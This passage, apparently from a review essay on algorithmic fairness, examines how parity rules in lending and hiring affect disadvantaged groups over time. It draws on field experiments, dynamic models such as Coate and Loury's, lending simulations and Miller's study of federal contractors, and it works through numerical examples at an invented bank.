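In the South African experiment, credit scores would have been a poor predictor of how people fared. Among applicants who had a score, its correlation with an overall index of wellbeing was −0.10, so people with higher scores were, if anything, slightly worse off. But these were all marginal applicants, and the relationship could be stronger in a population with a wider range of scores.

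Having a credit score had a small positive correlation with wellbeing (0.12). For someone outside the formal credit system, getting a score may therefore matter more than raising it by a few points.

A lender that judged the experiment by credit scores alone would have concluded that it had reached the top of the outcome curve. By the overall index of work, income, food, health and outlook, the curve was still rising, so the two measures support different cut-offs for the same loans and people.

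A loan can also leave a borrower better off even though it lowers their score, as it might for the applicant who needed her car repaired to keep her job. Another borrower might raise their score by repaying on time but be worse off because they skipped meals to make the payments.

The British study has no data on jobs or food, so it cannot rule out that some borrowers gained more from quick cash than they lost later. Gathergood and colleagues accept that this may be true in an emergency, but they conclude that the brief relief would have to be extremely valuable to outweigh the damage. That conclusion is reasonable given the 31-point rise in missed payments.

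### Which settings resemble the harmful part of the model

Payday lending in Britain before 2015 is the closest match, at least for credit standing. In Liu and colleagues' main example, a fairness constraint causes the harm by pushing lenders to make too many loans, whereas in Britain marginal borrowers were already worse off at the cut-offs the lenders had chosen for themselves. In such a market, a parity rule would help a disadvantaged group if lenders complied by lending less to it, and hurt the group if they lent more.

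Being selected does not appear to harm people near the usual cut-offs for South African consumer credit, digital loans in Kenya or admission to the University of California. Release before trial does not appear to harm defendants near the cut-off either, though the community bears some of the risk.

None of these experiments involved an ordinary bank moving its cut-off a long way to equalise rates. At the invented bank, an experiment near the cut-off would show a benefit, even though demographic parity would lower group A's average.

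A bank could find the score below which loans stop helping borrowers by approving a few people at random from every score band, as the Nigerian lender did when it ignored scores for half of its applicants. Wellbeing improved there, which suggests that lending far below the cut-off can help when loans are very small. Testing this with mortgages would be much more expensive, and a default would cost the borrower far more than one on a $15 loan.

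## Do equal rates in every round close the gap over many rounds?

The experiments on marginal applicants measure the effects of a single decision. But a bank lends every year, and many of its applicants are people it approved or refused before, which may have changed their chance of repaying. If the bank equalises rates every year, the groups may become more alike until the constraint makes no difference, or they may become less alike even though the bank passes its fairness test every time. The evidence comes mostly from mathematical models and simulations, in which researchers choose how people respond to decisions.

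### A model of who qualifies next

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models people as either qualified or unqualified. In lending, a qualified person is one who would repay. The lender cannot see who is qualified, so it relies on a score. It maximises profit in each round, with or without a fairness constraint, and ignores later rounds.

After each decision, people can gain or lose their qualification. Let T(y, d) be the chance that someone is qualified in the next round, where y is 1 if they are qualified now and d is 1 if they get a loan. These four probabilities can differ between groups. A group's base rate b then changes as follows:

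next b = g₁ × b + g₀ × (1 − b)

Here g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how often the lender approves such people, which is the true positive rate (TPR) for the qualified and the false positive rate (FPR) for the unqualified:

g₁ = TPR × T(1, 1) + (1 − TPR) × T(1, 0)

g₀ = FPR × T(0, 1) + (1 − FPR) × T(0, 0)

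The group is in long-run equilibrium when b stops changing, because as many people gain their qualification in each round as lose it. Setting next b equal to b gives:

b = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀)

The lender's cut-off also depends on the base rate, since an applicant with a given score is more likely to repay in a group where more people repay. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cut-off changes smoothly with that rate.

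### One constraint with opposite effects

The same constraint can narrow or widen a gap. Suppose, for example, that a lender gives applicants a test with three possible results, and the test works equally well in groups A and B.

| Test result | Share of qualified people | Share of unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 10% |
| Unclear | 30% | 30% |
| Weak | 10% | 60% |

This lender loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on applicants with a 50% chance of repaying. An unclear result is equally common among qualified and unqualified people, so an applicant who gets one has the same chance of repaying as the average member of their group. Without a fairness constraint, the lender approves applicants with unclear results only if their group's average chance of repaying is above 50%.

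Equal opportunity requires the lender to treat applicants with unclear results the same way in both groups. If A is 18% of the population and B is 82%, as in the earlier examples, the lender approves these applicants in both groups, because refusing those in B would cost the lender too much.

Now suppose loans help people become or stay qualified:

| Chance of being qualified next round | A, with loan | A, without loan | B, with loan | B, without loan |
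|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unqualified now | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With no constraint, the lender approves only those applicants in A with strong results, who make up 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people. Then g₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and g₀ = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, so A's base rate settles at 0.13/0.45, or 29%. Under equal opportunity, the approval rates rise to 90% and 40%, and the base rate settles at 49%. It reaches only 38% in the first round, so a one-step analysis would miss more than half of the improvement.

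Swapping the "with loan" and "without loan" columns within each group gives the opposite effect. After the swap, getting a loan makes people less likely to be qualified later, perhaps because they no longer feel they have to try.

| | A, unconstrained | A, equal opportunity | B, either rule | Gap, unconstrained | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans help people qualify | 29% | 49% | 76% | 47 points | 27 points |
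| Loans weaken effort | 49% | 37% | 60% | 11 points | 23 points |

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for groups whose scores mean the same thing but whose members respond differently to decisions, provided there is only one equilibrium. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity can widen the long-run gap if acceptance helps both qualified and unqualified people, or narrow it if acceptance weakens the effort of both, and the disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases.

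The gap can narrow without any gain for the disadvantaged group. If A were 60% of the population in the first version of the example, the lender would comply by refusing applicants with unclear results in both groups. The gap would shrink from 47 points to 35, but only because B's base rate would fall from 76% to 64%.

### Loans that help some people and hurt others

Lending often fits neither of these cases, because a loan may help a borrower who repays and hurt one who defaults. Zhang and colleagues warn that in such mixed cases, slight changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion.

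The example can also show this if we change only the figures for unqualified people in A. Suppose they have a 0.3 chance of becoming qualified if the lender refuses them. Equal opportunity then raises A's base rate from 47% to 49% if a loan cuts that chance to 0.1, but lowers it from 46% to 44% if a loan cuts the chance to zero. A regulator would need very good data to tell these two situations apart.

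Zhang and colleagues show that a profit-maximising lender can sometimes bring both groups to the same base rate without any constraint. In such cases, adding either constraint pushes the base rates apart if equally qualified people in the two groups tend to have different scores.

In another case, qualified people score similarly in both groups, but unqualified people tend to score lower in one group than in the other. These lower-scoring people get fewer loans and so fewer chances to improve. If loans help everyone and are profitable enough for the lender, equal opportunity narrows the resulting gap. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may leave the other group behind instead.

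Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the 2003 credit-score data, assuming that a loan always improves a person's later chance of repaying. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. It brought Black and white borrowers to roughly equal rates when both groups responded to loans the same way. When the researchers gave Black borrowers lower chances of becoming or staying creditworthy, inequality increased.

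Some populations never reach a stable state. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations based on COMPAS data with no fairness constraint, trying 125 combinations of probabilities. Where detention made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling in 29% of cases. This is probably because courts detain fewer people when reoffending falls, and reoffending then rises again. Audits of such a system in consecutive years could reach opposite conclusions.

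Helping people after the decision can work better than moving the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four probabilities raises a group's equilibrium base rate. In the version of the example where loans help, suppose advice for borrowers in A raises a qualified borrower's chance of staying qualified from 0.8 to 0.9. With no constraint, A's base rate rises only from 29% to 33%, because few people get loans. With both the advice and equal opportunity, it reaches 61%.

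At 61%, approving applicants in A with unclear results is profitable, so the lender would keep approving them even if the regulator lifted the constraint. The advice has created two possible equilibria, and a temporary constraint moves the group to the better one. Without the advice, A would return to 29% once the constraint was lifted.

### What the early simulations added

Real lending is too complex to model easily with equations, so researchers also simulate it. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a set of tools for such simulations and a lending simulation from *Fairness Is Not Static*, a paper by Alexander D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google. The lending simulation extends the one-step model of Liu and colleagues to many rounds. Borrowers can apply again, and each repayment or default changes their credit score and their group's average.

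In a simulation by Palit and colleagues, a lender that equalised true positive rates at every step harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising lender did not. This agrees with the one-step model, in which equal opportunity can also cause harm. The simulation also showed that equal true positive rates in every round did not produce equal rates over the whole period, a problem that cannot appear in a single round.

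This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Suppose groups A and B each have 80 applicants who would repay in the first year, and in the second year B again has 80 but A has only 20.

| | True positive rate, both groups | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50% | 40 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
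| Year 2 | 90% | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Both years | | 58 of 100 (58%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity in both years, but creditworthy applicants in B have a better chance over the two years together because more of them applied in the generous year. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes measures that add up a group's benefits over all rounds before comparing groups. Such a measure would detect the difference, but an auditor would have to wait longer for a result.

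Later simulations used different long-term measures, and a profit-driven lender can do well on one and badly on another. *FairSense* (2025) found that a profit-maximising lender reduced long-term unfairness more than one constrained by equal opportunity. It took its assumptions about lending from earlier studies, so its agreement with them is only weak confirmation. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) simulated 10,000 steps of lending and found that profit-driven lenders approved a high share of creditworthy applicants in the advantaged group but a lower share in the disadvantaged one.

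### When the fairer rule also becomes the more profitable one

Researchers usually estimate how much a fairness rule costs a lender using data from before the lender adopts it. Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether that cost remains once the rule has changed the population. They compare rules that give different weights to fairness, none of which is both fairer and cheaper than another on the old data. They then test each rule on the population it produces.

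A fairer rule beats a less fair one after deployment if its effect on the population saves the lender at least as much as the rule cost it on the old data, and if the rule is still at least as fair as its rival. The rule must also either save the lender more than it cost or be strictly fairer than its rival.

This can happen at the invented bank, whose break-even point is 0.8. Suppose a repayment moves a borrower up one score band and the bank refuses anyone who has defaulted.

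| Success probability | Expected gain on the first loan | Expected gain in the next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 × 0.5 = +0.375 | +0.125 |
| 0.6 | −1.00 | 0.6 × (−0.25) = −0.15 | −1.15 |

Lending to the 0.75 band loses money at first but pays off over two rounds, because borrowers who repay become good customers. It also raises the average borrower's credit score, so the bank and its borrowers both gain. Lending to the 0.6 band loses money in both rounds. A small move towards fairness can therefore benefit the bank even when a large one does not.

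Valdrighi and colleagues compare the rules only in the later round, so their result is weaker than the two-round total in this example. They prove that if the lender pursues fairness without lowering any group's acceptance rate, giving fairness little or no weight is a poor choice for both sides under one main condition. Accepting applicants at the lender's break-even point must leave them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. If the lender instead equalises rates, its gains from the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses from the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

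They tested this on the 2003 credit data with fairness weights from 0 to 1. A borrower lost 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, while the reward for repayment varied. The original cut-off for Black applicants was again about 655. The middle row is the case described earlier.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer rule beats | Cut-off for Black applicants at the top of that range |
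|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases. The more a repayment helps a borrower, the further the lender can lower its cut-off for Black applicants before the advantage ends.

However, a gain for the lender does not prove that borrowers are better off. A lender that counts only profit and loss can refuse people who have defaulted, so the harm that defaulting does to them does not reduce its later profit. Near the break-even point, its later gain depends on how much successful borrowers improve by repaying.

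A lender judged by accuracy can score better when defaults lower borrowers' chances of repaying, as in the credit-data test described earlier. Refusing someone with a 50% chance of repaying is a mistake half the time, but if a default has cut that chance to 20%, refusing them is a mistake only 20% of the time.

Equal opportunity can have the same flaw, because it doesn't count refusals of people who would default. If being refused hurts people's prospects more than defaulting does, a lender that refuses more people may later record fewer wrongful refusals, because fewer of the people it turns away are still creditworthy.

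### Paying for fairness early

Valdrighi and colleagues leave the case of many rounds to future work, but Jabbari and Wang study it. They define fairness as a small gap between the groups' average scores after the decisions. In a single round, a lender may have to give up almost all its profit to meet this standard, even if the groups start out nearly identical.

One proposed policy is for the lender to lend to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, even if it loses money on some of them at first. Scores have a maximum, so people in both groups eventually reach it and the gap closes. The lender takes its losses while people's scores are rising and earns the most it can from them afterwards. In a simulation of a million people over 100 steps, this policy reduced the gap and earned more than any of the alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

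The proof makes strong assumptions. In the version where every outcome changes a person's score, it assumes that the people the lender invests in almost never fail, and that each success cuts their chance of failing next time by at least two thirds. But in the invented population, a quarter of the borrowers in the 0.75 band default on their first loan. Many of them would then fall to a score at which further loans do harm on average, even though the average borrower in the band gains.

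A second version of the model replaces these assumptions with repeated trials. The lender gives each person many chances before updating their score, so luck matters less. This version may suit small loans better than mortgages. In both versions, the policy excludes people whom a loan is expected to harm, so any part of the gap that comes from them can remain.

### Equal decisions compared with equal wealth

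Palit and colleagues built Eutopia, a lending simulator in which the lender's decisions also affect who applies. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting characteristics drawn from US census income data. People gain wealth if they repay a loan, and their wealth stays the same if they default or are refused. They apply more often when their group is richer and when the lender has recently approved more of its members.

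The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning, adjusting it by trial and error to increase a reward. Palit and colleagues compared rewards that combined profit with either fairness in decisions, measured by true positive rates, or fairness in outcomes, measured by average wealth. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learner that accounts for how applicants respond to its policy.

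| What the lender pursues, besides profit | Profit, millions | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth divided by growth in women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| A smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| A higher true positive rate for the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| A smaller gap in average wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Higher average wealth for the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

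Penalising the gap in true positive rates barely reduced the wealth gap. The lender soon met the criterion and went back to pursuing profit. But men started out richer and applied more often, and equal treatment of applicants did not offset this difference in who applied. Men ended up filing four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person.

The lender also reached fewer and fewer women. The share of women it lent to in each episode of 200 decision steps peaked at about 5% to 7%, but fell to 1.8% when it pursued equal true positive rates. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan under the different versions of equal opportunity, whereas almost everyone got one at some point under the wealth-gap penalty.

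Palit and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that lenders should measure fairness by outcomes. Penalising the wealth gap worked well and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. But trying to raise the worse-off group's average wealth produced a larger gap than ignoring fairness did, apparently because the lender kept favouring women after they had caught up. The decision-based version of that goal produced a much smaller average gap, though its results varied widely between runs.

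The learning method also mattered. A lender that did not account for applicants' responses usually ended up approving almost everyone, whatever its fairness goal. Even when it penalised the wealth gap, it finished with an average gap of 745, compared with 47 for the lender that did account for responses.

In another simulation that lets people drop out, *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* also found that parity rules did not guarantee long-term fairness, although they reduced immediate gaps in dropout. To detect this problem, a bank needs to record how many people in each group apply and what happens to those who do.

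### Gaps that return by chance

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows that gaps can appear between two groups even when they start out identical, respond identically to decisions and face a rule that satisfies equalized odds in every round.

In their model, a college has places for a fixed share of the population. Each person is either a high type, with good prospects of success, or a low type. The college admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types. Within each type, it admits the same share of both groups. People who attend have a high chance, p, of being high types in the next generation. High types who miss out have a much lower chance, and low types who miss out stay low types.

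With places for 30% of people and p = 0.9, the share of high types in each group tends towards 27%. Luck still sometimes pushes the groups apart, and the gap closes slowly because the group with more high types gets more places. The effects of luck or past discrimination last longer when a place is more valuable. The model's equations imply that half of a small gap disappears in about five generations when p = 0.9, but that this takes about 48 generations when p = 0.99 and college almost guarantees success.

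Luck matters most in small populations with few places. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 100 generations with places for 10% of people. With about ten people in each group, the high types sometimes came almost entirely from one group. With 100 people in each, the largest gaps were still about half the maximum possible. Gaps from luck alone nearly vanish in large populations, so these results apply better to promotions in a small firm than to national university admissions.

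The outcome changes if the leading group also has a slight advantage outside college, perhaps because its members help one another find jobs. Suppose people who miss out on college have a 3% chance of becoming high types if they belong to the leading group, and no chance otherwise. Solving the model's equations with the same 30% of places and p = 0.9 gives a permanent gap, with high types making up 35% of the leading group and 20% of the other. The college admits 37% of the leading group and 23% of the other, and still satisfies equalized odds in every round. If the 3% chance is raised to 15%, the trailing group eventually gets no places.

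Reaching parity once is therefore no reason to stop checking. Equalized odds cannot remove the permanent gap, because the advantage arises among people the college does not admit. Removing the gap would require helping those people directly or changing how many places each group receives.

### Which assumptions cause the disagreements

In all the models, equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal prospects in the long run. The models predict different long-run outcomes, mainly because they use different assumptions about failure, applications and scarcity.

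In the Google simulation, equal opportunity caused long-run harm that profit maximisation avoided, whereas in Eutopia the two policies led to similarly large gaps between groups. A default lowers a borrower's credit score in the Google simulation, so lending to people who are unlikely to repay can hurt them. But a default in Eutopia costs the borrower nothing, so extra lending cannot make anyone poorer. The gap there grows because the richer group applies more often, and a profit-maximising lender does nothing to correct that.

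The harm that default does to borrowers also explains why demographic parity looks better in Zhang and colleagues' credit simulation than in Liu and colleagues' one-step model. The simulation assumes that a loan improves every borrower's later chance of repaying, even if they default, which gives a clear advantage to the rule that makes the most loans to the disadvantaged group. The British payday-loan results make this assumption doubtful for expensive short-term credit, although it may be reasonable for loans that come with training or support.

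Jabbari and Wang are more optimistic than Pokharel and colleagues, whose model produces permanent gaps, because the two models treat scarcity differently. Jabbari and Wang's lender can serve everyone who would benefit, and people who reach the maximum score stop pulling ahead. Pokharel and colleagues' college has a fixed number of places, so a group that is ahead leaves fewer for the other. Lending resembles the first model when capital is plentiful, and selective admissions resemble the second.

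A lender could also use the random approvals described earlier to learn which model fits its own customers, if it followed both borrowers and refused applicants into later rounds. It would need to record who applies again, and to lend to a random sample of them to see who repays. One round of this data could show whether loans help people qualify or leave them further behind, though it would not reveal the equilibrium.

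## How do applicants and employers change their behaviour in response?

The models of repeated lending mostly gave people fixed chances of becoming or staying qualified. Real applicants choose whether to train, apply or make an effort, partly based on how they expect a decision-maker to judge them. Employers choose how carefully to assess applicants. A fairness rule can change all these choices, and so affect who is qualified as well as who gets selected.

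### Two self-confirming outcomes for identical groups

Economists studied this problem in hiring long before it came up in machine learning. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled employers who fill two kinds of job. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only people who have trained can do the demanding one, which every worker prefers. Training costs some people more than others. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect signal, such as a test, and on which of two groups each worker belongs to. Both groups have the same range of training costs, and the signal is equally accurate for both.

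Suppose the test has three possible results:

| Test result | Share of trained workers | Share of untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 0% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20% |
| Fail | 0% | 80% |

Promotion to the demanding job is worth 0.7 units to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer loses 1.5 times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it breaks even on a worker with a 60% chance of having trained. A worker with an unclear result has that chance if half of their group has trained. Employers therefore promote people with unclear results only from groups in which they believe at least half have trained.

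If employers promote only those who pass, training raises a worker's chance of promotion from zero to 70%. That is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the 49% of workers with costs below 0.49 train. If employers also promote people with unclear results, training raises the chance from 20% to 100%. That is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% train. Either belief can therefore confirm itself, and employers can hold one about group A and the other about group B:

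| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with unclear results | Refused | Promoted |
| Share who train | 49% | 56% |
| Selection rate | 34% | 65% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 100% |

The employers' low opinion of A is accurate only because of the standard they apply to it. No single employer can change this outcome by being lenient, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer will assess them, and one employer hardly affects the reward for training. Coate and Loury show that workers and employers would both do better if employers held the more favourable belief about A.

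### How an equal-hiring rule can work or backfire

Suppose a regulator requires demographic parity in promotions. Employers start by promoting members of A with unclear results. They lose very little by this because 59% of these people have trained. A's selection rate rises to 59.2%, still 5.6 percentage points below B's. Employers can close the gap by refusing some members of B with unclear results or by promoting some members of A who failed the test.

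If A is 18% of the workforce, employers lose less by refusing members of B. Members of A now face the lenient standard, so 56% of them train. The share of B who train dips to about 54% and then recovers. Within a few rounds, 56% of each group trains and the stereotype is permanently gone, so employers would keep treating the groups alike if the regulator lifted the rule.

If A is only 5% of the workforce, the same rule makes A less qualified. Out of every 1,000 workers, an employer would have to either refuse 53 profitable members of B or promote about three members of A who failed, so it promotes the three. But this gives untrained members of A a better chance of promotion, which reduces the benefit of training, and the share of A who train falls to 48%. Employers then have to promote more people who failed, which weakens the incentive further. The share settles at 44%, down from 49% at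 the start, while B's stays at 56%. Selection rates are equal in every round, but employers correctly believe that members of A are less qualified. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium. With these numbers, it arises when A is less than about 9% of the workforce, so the smallest minorities are at the greatest risk, as in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

The rule does not always backfire for small groups. Coate and Loury suggest, as a rough guide, that it eliminates the stereotype if the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Suppose promotion is worth only 0.5 units and employers gain 1.15 times as much from a trained worker as they lose on an untrained one. The rule then raises the share of group A that trains from 35% to 40%, even when A is 5% of the workforce.

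### Rules that preserve the reason to train

Equal opportunity would work in the case where demographic parity backfires. No trained worker fails the test, so promoting people who failed doesn't help equalise true positive rates. Employers therefore have to treat unclear results the same way in both groups. When B is 95% of the workforce, they promote people with unclear results in both groups, and the share of A who train rises to 56%. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need to know which unpromoted workers had trained.

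Coate and Loury considered a simpler rule, under which employers must treat equal test results equally. They set it aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer relied on. A complete log of an automated score's inputs would give the regulator part of that information, but an employer can still add its own judgment to the score.

Coate and Loury prefer to reward workers directly. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 units for each promoted member of A raises the share who train under the strict standard to 50.4%. Employers then start promoting people with unclear results, and the regulator can withdraw the bonus. A bonus this small is enough only because the example starts just below the tipping point. A large subsidy to employers can backfire as parity does, by leading them to lower the standard. Bonuses for workers don't help a group from which employers promote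 nobody, because none of its members expects to collect one and so none trains for it. Coate and Loury think an equal-hiring rule may then be the only way to make progress.

### When training costs one group more

Many real groups start out different. If members of A went to worse schools, training may be harder for them. Coate and Loury show that a modest push towards equal hiring can then widen the skills gap if the standards for both groups are already lenient, but narrows it if they are strict.

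*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2018) assumes that a better group reputation lowers the cost of training for the group's next generation. Reputation here means the share of the group's members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. In this model, group-blind hiring can preserve inequality indefinitely. Members of A train less than equally able members of the other group because training costs them more, so fewer of them get skilled jobs and the group's reputation stays low.

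Hu and Chen propose demographic parity at the point of entry only:

1. Workers decide how much to train.
2. Firms in a temporary job market hire the same share of each group, which means asking for less training from A.
3. The workers they hire do well or badly, depending on their qualifications and effort.
4. These workers move to a permanent job market, where firms look only at each person's record.
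5. Each group's results set the cost of training for the next generation.

Suppose 80% of qualified workers do well in their jobs and 40% of unqualified ones do. A 10-point gap in qualifications between the groups then becomes a 4-point gap in results. If that leads to a gap of at most 4 points in the next generation's qualifications, that generation's gap in results is at most 1.6 points. The groups converge, and firms eventually hire equal shares without needing the rule.

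The result holds only if ability has the same distribution in both groups and permanent employers ignore group membership. The proof also relies on an unproven assumption that a gap in reputation does not create a larger gap in qualifications. If each point of reputation were worth three points of qualifications, the 4-point reputation gap in the example would create a 12-point gap in qualifications, and the groups would move apart despite the rule.

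Hu and Chen also prove that the rule leaves no one worse off than group-blind hiring if demand for skilled workers is strong enough to keep their wage at its maximum. The members of B who lose temporary jobs in the model would not have performed well enough to get permanent ones. This argument leaves out the wages they would have earned in those temporary jobs.

Demographic parity does not lead to patronizing here, because firms can observe training directly. A lower requirement still excludes anyone who does not meet it, whereas employers in Coate and Loury's model promote people who have not trained. Everyone also faces the same standard later. Parity therefore looks safer for internships or entry-level jobs than for final promotions, as long as the entry requirement measures real preparation.

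### Whether responses can dissolve the conflict between criteria

The conflict between parity criteria would disappear if a hiring rule led both groups to become equally qualified. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask whether one rule can equalize base rates and satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity after people respond to it.

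When employers use a single score and a cut-off for each group, equalising error rates provably cannot close the gap between the groups. If an interview is equally accurate for both groups, equal error rates require the same cut-off, which gives both groups the same reward for improving. A group that starts with lower skills or higher training costs therefore stays behind. A different cut-off might help that group catch up, but the error rates would no longer match.

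An employer has more options if it scores several skills. It can choose the weights on skills that people can improve so that both groups end up equally productive, then use the weights on skills they cannot improve to adjust the error rates without affecting anyone's effort. Somerstep and colleagues prove that many such sets of weights exist if there are enough skills of both kinds. In a simulated labour market, their algorithm almost eliminated the gaps between the groups on its training data, but some gaps remained on new workers.

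The proof covers groups that differ in starting skills or in how hard it is for them to improve, but not both, although the simulation included both differences. The employer must also know how people will respond to any rule it might choose. Somerstep and colleagues present the result as a way to repair past inequality without unequal treatment, and they define equal treatment as equal selection and error rates. But the weights differ by group, so two applicants with identical interview results could get different decisions. An American employer that did this by race or sex would face the same legal risks as one that used separate cut-offs.

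### How far refused applicants have to climb

Another approach is to measure whether refused people have a realistic route to acceptance. Guldogan and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, propose that refused people in each group should be equally likely to be able to qualify with a limited amount of effort:

P(D′ = 1 | D = 0, G = A) = P(D′ = 1 | D = 0, G = B)

Here D′ is the best decision a person could get with effort up to a chosen limit. Only real improvements count, such as a higher salary or better grades, and not changes that affect the score without affecting the person's chance of success.

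Gohar and colleagues set this criterion beside two earlier ones, bounded effort and equal recourse. The invented bank, which lends only to the top score band, fails all three. Suppose the limit is the effort it takes to move up one band:

| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal improvability | Share of refused people who could qualify | 11% | 50% |
| Bounded effort | Share of the whole group that is refused but could qualify | 10% | 20% |
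| Equal recourse | Average number of bands a refused person must climb | 2.6 | 1.75 |

Bounded effort can make the gap between groups look small when the bank refuses many more people in one group, as it does here. Equal recourse uses an average, which a few people very far from the cut-off can distort. Equal improvability avoids both problems. In simulations over several rounds, Guldogan and colleagues found that training a classifier to satisfy equal improvability helped make the groups' characteristics more alike.

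But the criterion counts everyone who could qualify, whether or not they would choose to. It uses the same measure of effort for both groups, so it leaves out the difference in training costs that Hu and Chen's model depends on. It also leaves out people who never apply, so a lender could satisfy it even as one group gradually stopped applying.

### Evidence from federal contractors

The best evidence on whether a temporary rule has lasting effects comes from American firms with government contracts. Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965 and revoked in 2025, required larger contractors to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. This requirement applied only while a firm held a contract.

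*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) uses the reports on workforce composition that private employers filed with the government from 1978 to 2004. Miller's main sample contains 36,030 workplaces, at 8,532 firms, that became government contractors and later stopped. He tracked the Black share of employees at each workplace before and after each change, and compared these workplaces with about 162,000 that never held a contract. He assumes that the timing of contracts depends mainly on what the government is buying, not on a firm's plans for hiring Black workers.

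| Period | Yearly change in Black share, relative to non-contractors |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 points |
| Before the last contract ended | +0.32 points |
| After the last contract ended | +0.17 points |

The flat trend before the first contract supports the assumption about timing. Over the five years after a workplace first became subject to the order, the Black share of its workforce rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 6% of the starting average of 13.5%. The share rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. Growth slowed when the contracts ended, but the gains were still visible more than a decade later.

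After a contract ended, the Black share of the workforce rose at a similar pace whether or not the workplace later won another, which suggests that firms were not just keeping up their efforts in the hope of winning one. The share also kept rising both at workplaces that grew after losing a contract and at those that shrank, so the increase does not simply reflect who left when firms cut jobs.

Miller favours the explanation that the order led employers to invest in better ways of assessing candidates, such as job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools. If employers had been worse at judging Black candidates, better methods would lead them to hire more of them, and a firm has little reason to drop the methods once it has paid for them. The evidence is indirect. Earlier research found that contractors used more screening methods than similar firms, and Miller found that the Black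 share of employees rose as employers grew, when they also tend to screen more. He cannot rule out other explanations, such as new employees referring people they know or managers revising their beliefs.

Models in which workers decide whether to train do not explain Miller's result well. Workers look for jobs across a whole labour market, so one firm's contract hardly changes their reward for training. The study therefore tests neither Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium nor Hu and Chen's route to equality. Its result fits better with Hardt and colleagues' argument that a fairness constraint can push a decision-maker to predict better. Miller's data do not include productivity, so he infers that the extra hiring suited employers from the fact that they continued it when they no longer had to.

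The effect may also have been specific to its period. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a 2022 Census Bureau working paper, applied a design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014. It found that becoming a contractor had no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Employers may already have adopted better screening by then, which would have left the order less to change, or the order may have stopped influencing them.

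Neither study covers automated scoring, which could change the result in two ways. First, an employer that buys a hiring score and achieves parity by moving one group's cut-off learns nothing new about assessing candidates, and it can move the cut-off back when the rule ends. Second, if most employers in an industry used the same score, a fairness rule for that score would change the reward for training across the whole market. Coate and Loury's model describes that situation, but comparing individual firms cannot test it.

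## Can scores, labels and future effects be measured well enough?

The positions described so far depend on different measurements. A single risk cut-off requires accurate scores, equal opportunity requires data on who would have repaid, and a welfare-based rule requires an estimate of how a loan affects the borrower. Demographic parity is easier to check, but finding out whether it helps anyone requires the same data as a welfare forecast.

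### Scores that underrate a group

Suppose the invented bank's score mistakenly puts half of group A's top band into the second band, perhaps because those people have short credit histories. The unconstrained bank then lends to 5 of every 100 members of A instead of 10.

| Rule | A's average change, accurate scores | A's average change, underrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | +5.25 | +2.6 |
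| Equal opportunity | +4.1 | +4.1 |
| Demographic parity | −7.9 | −7.9 |

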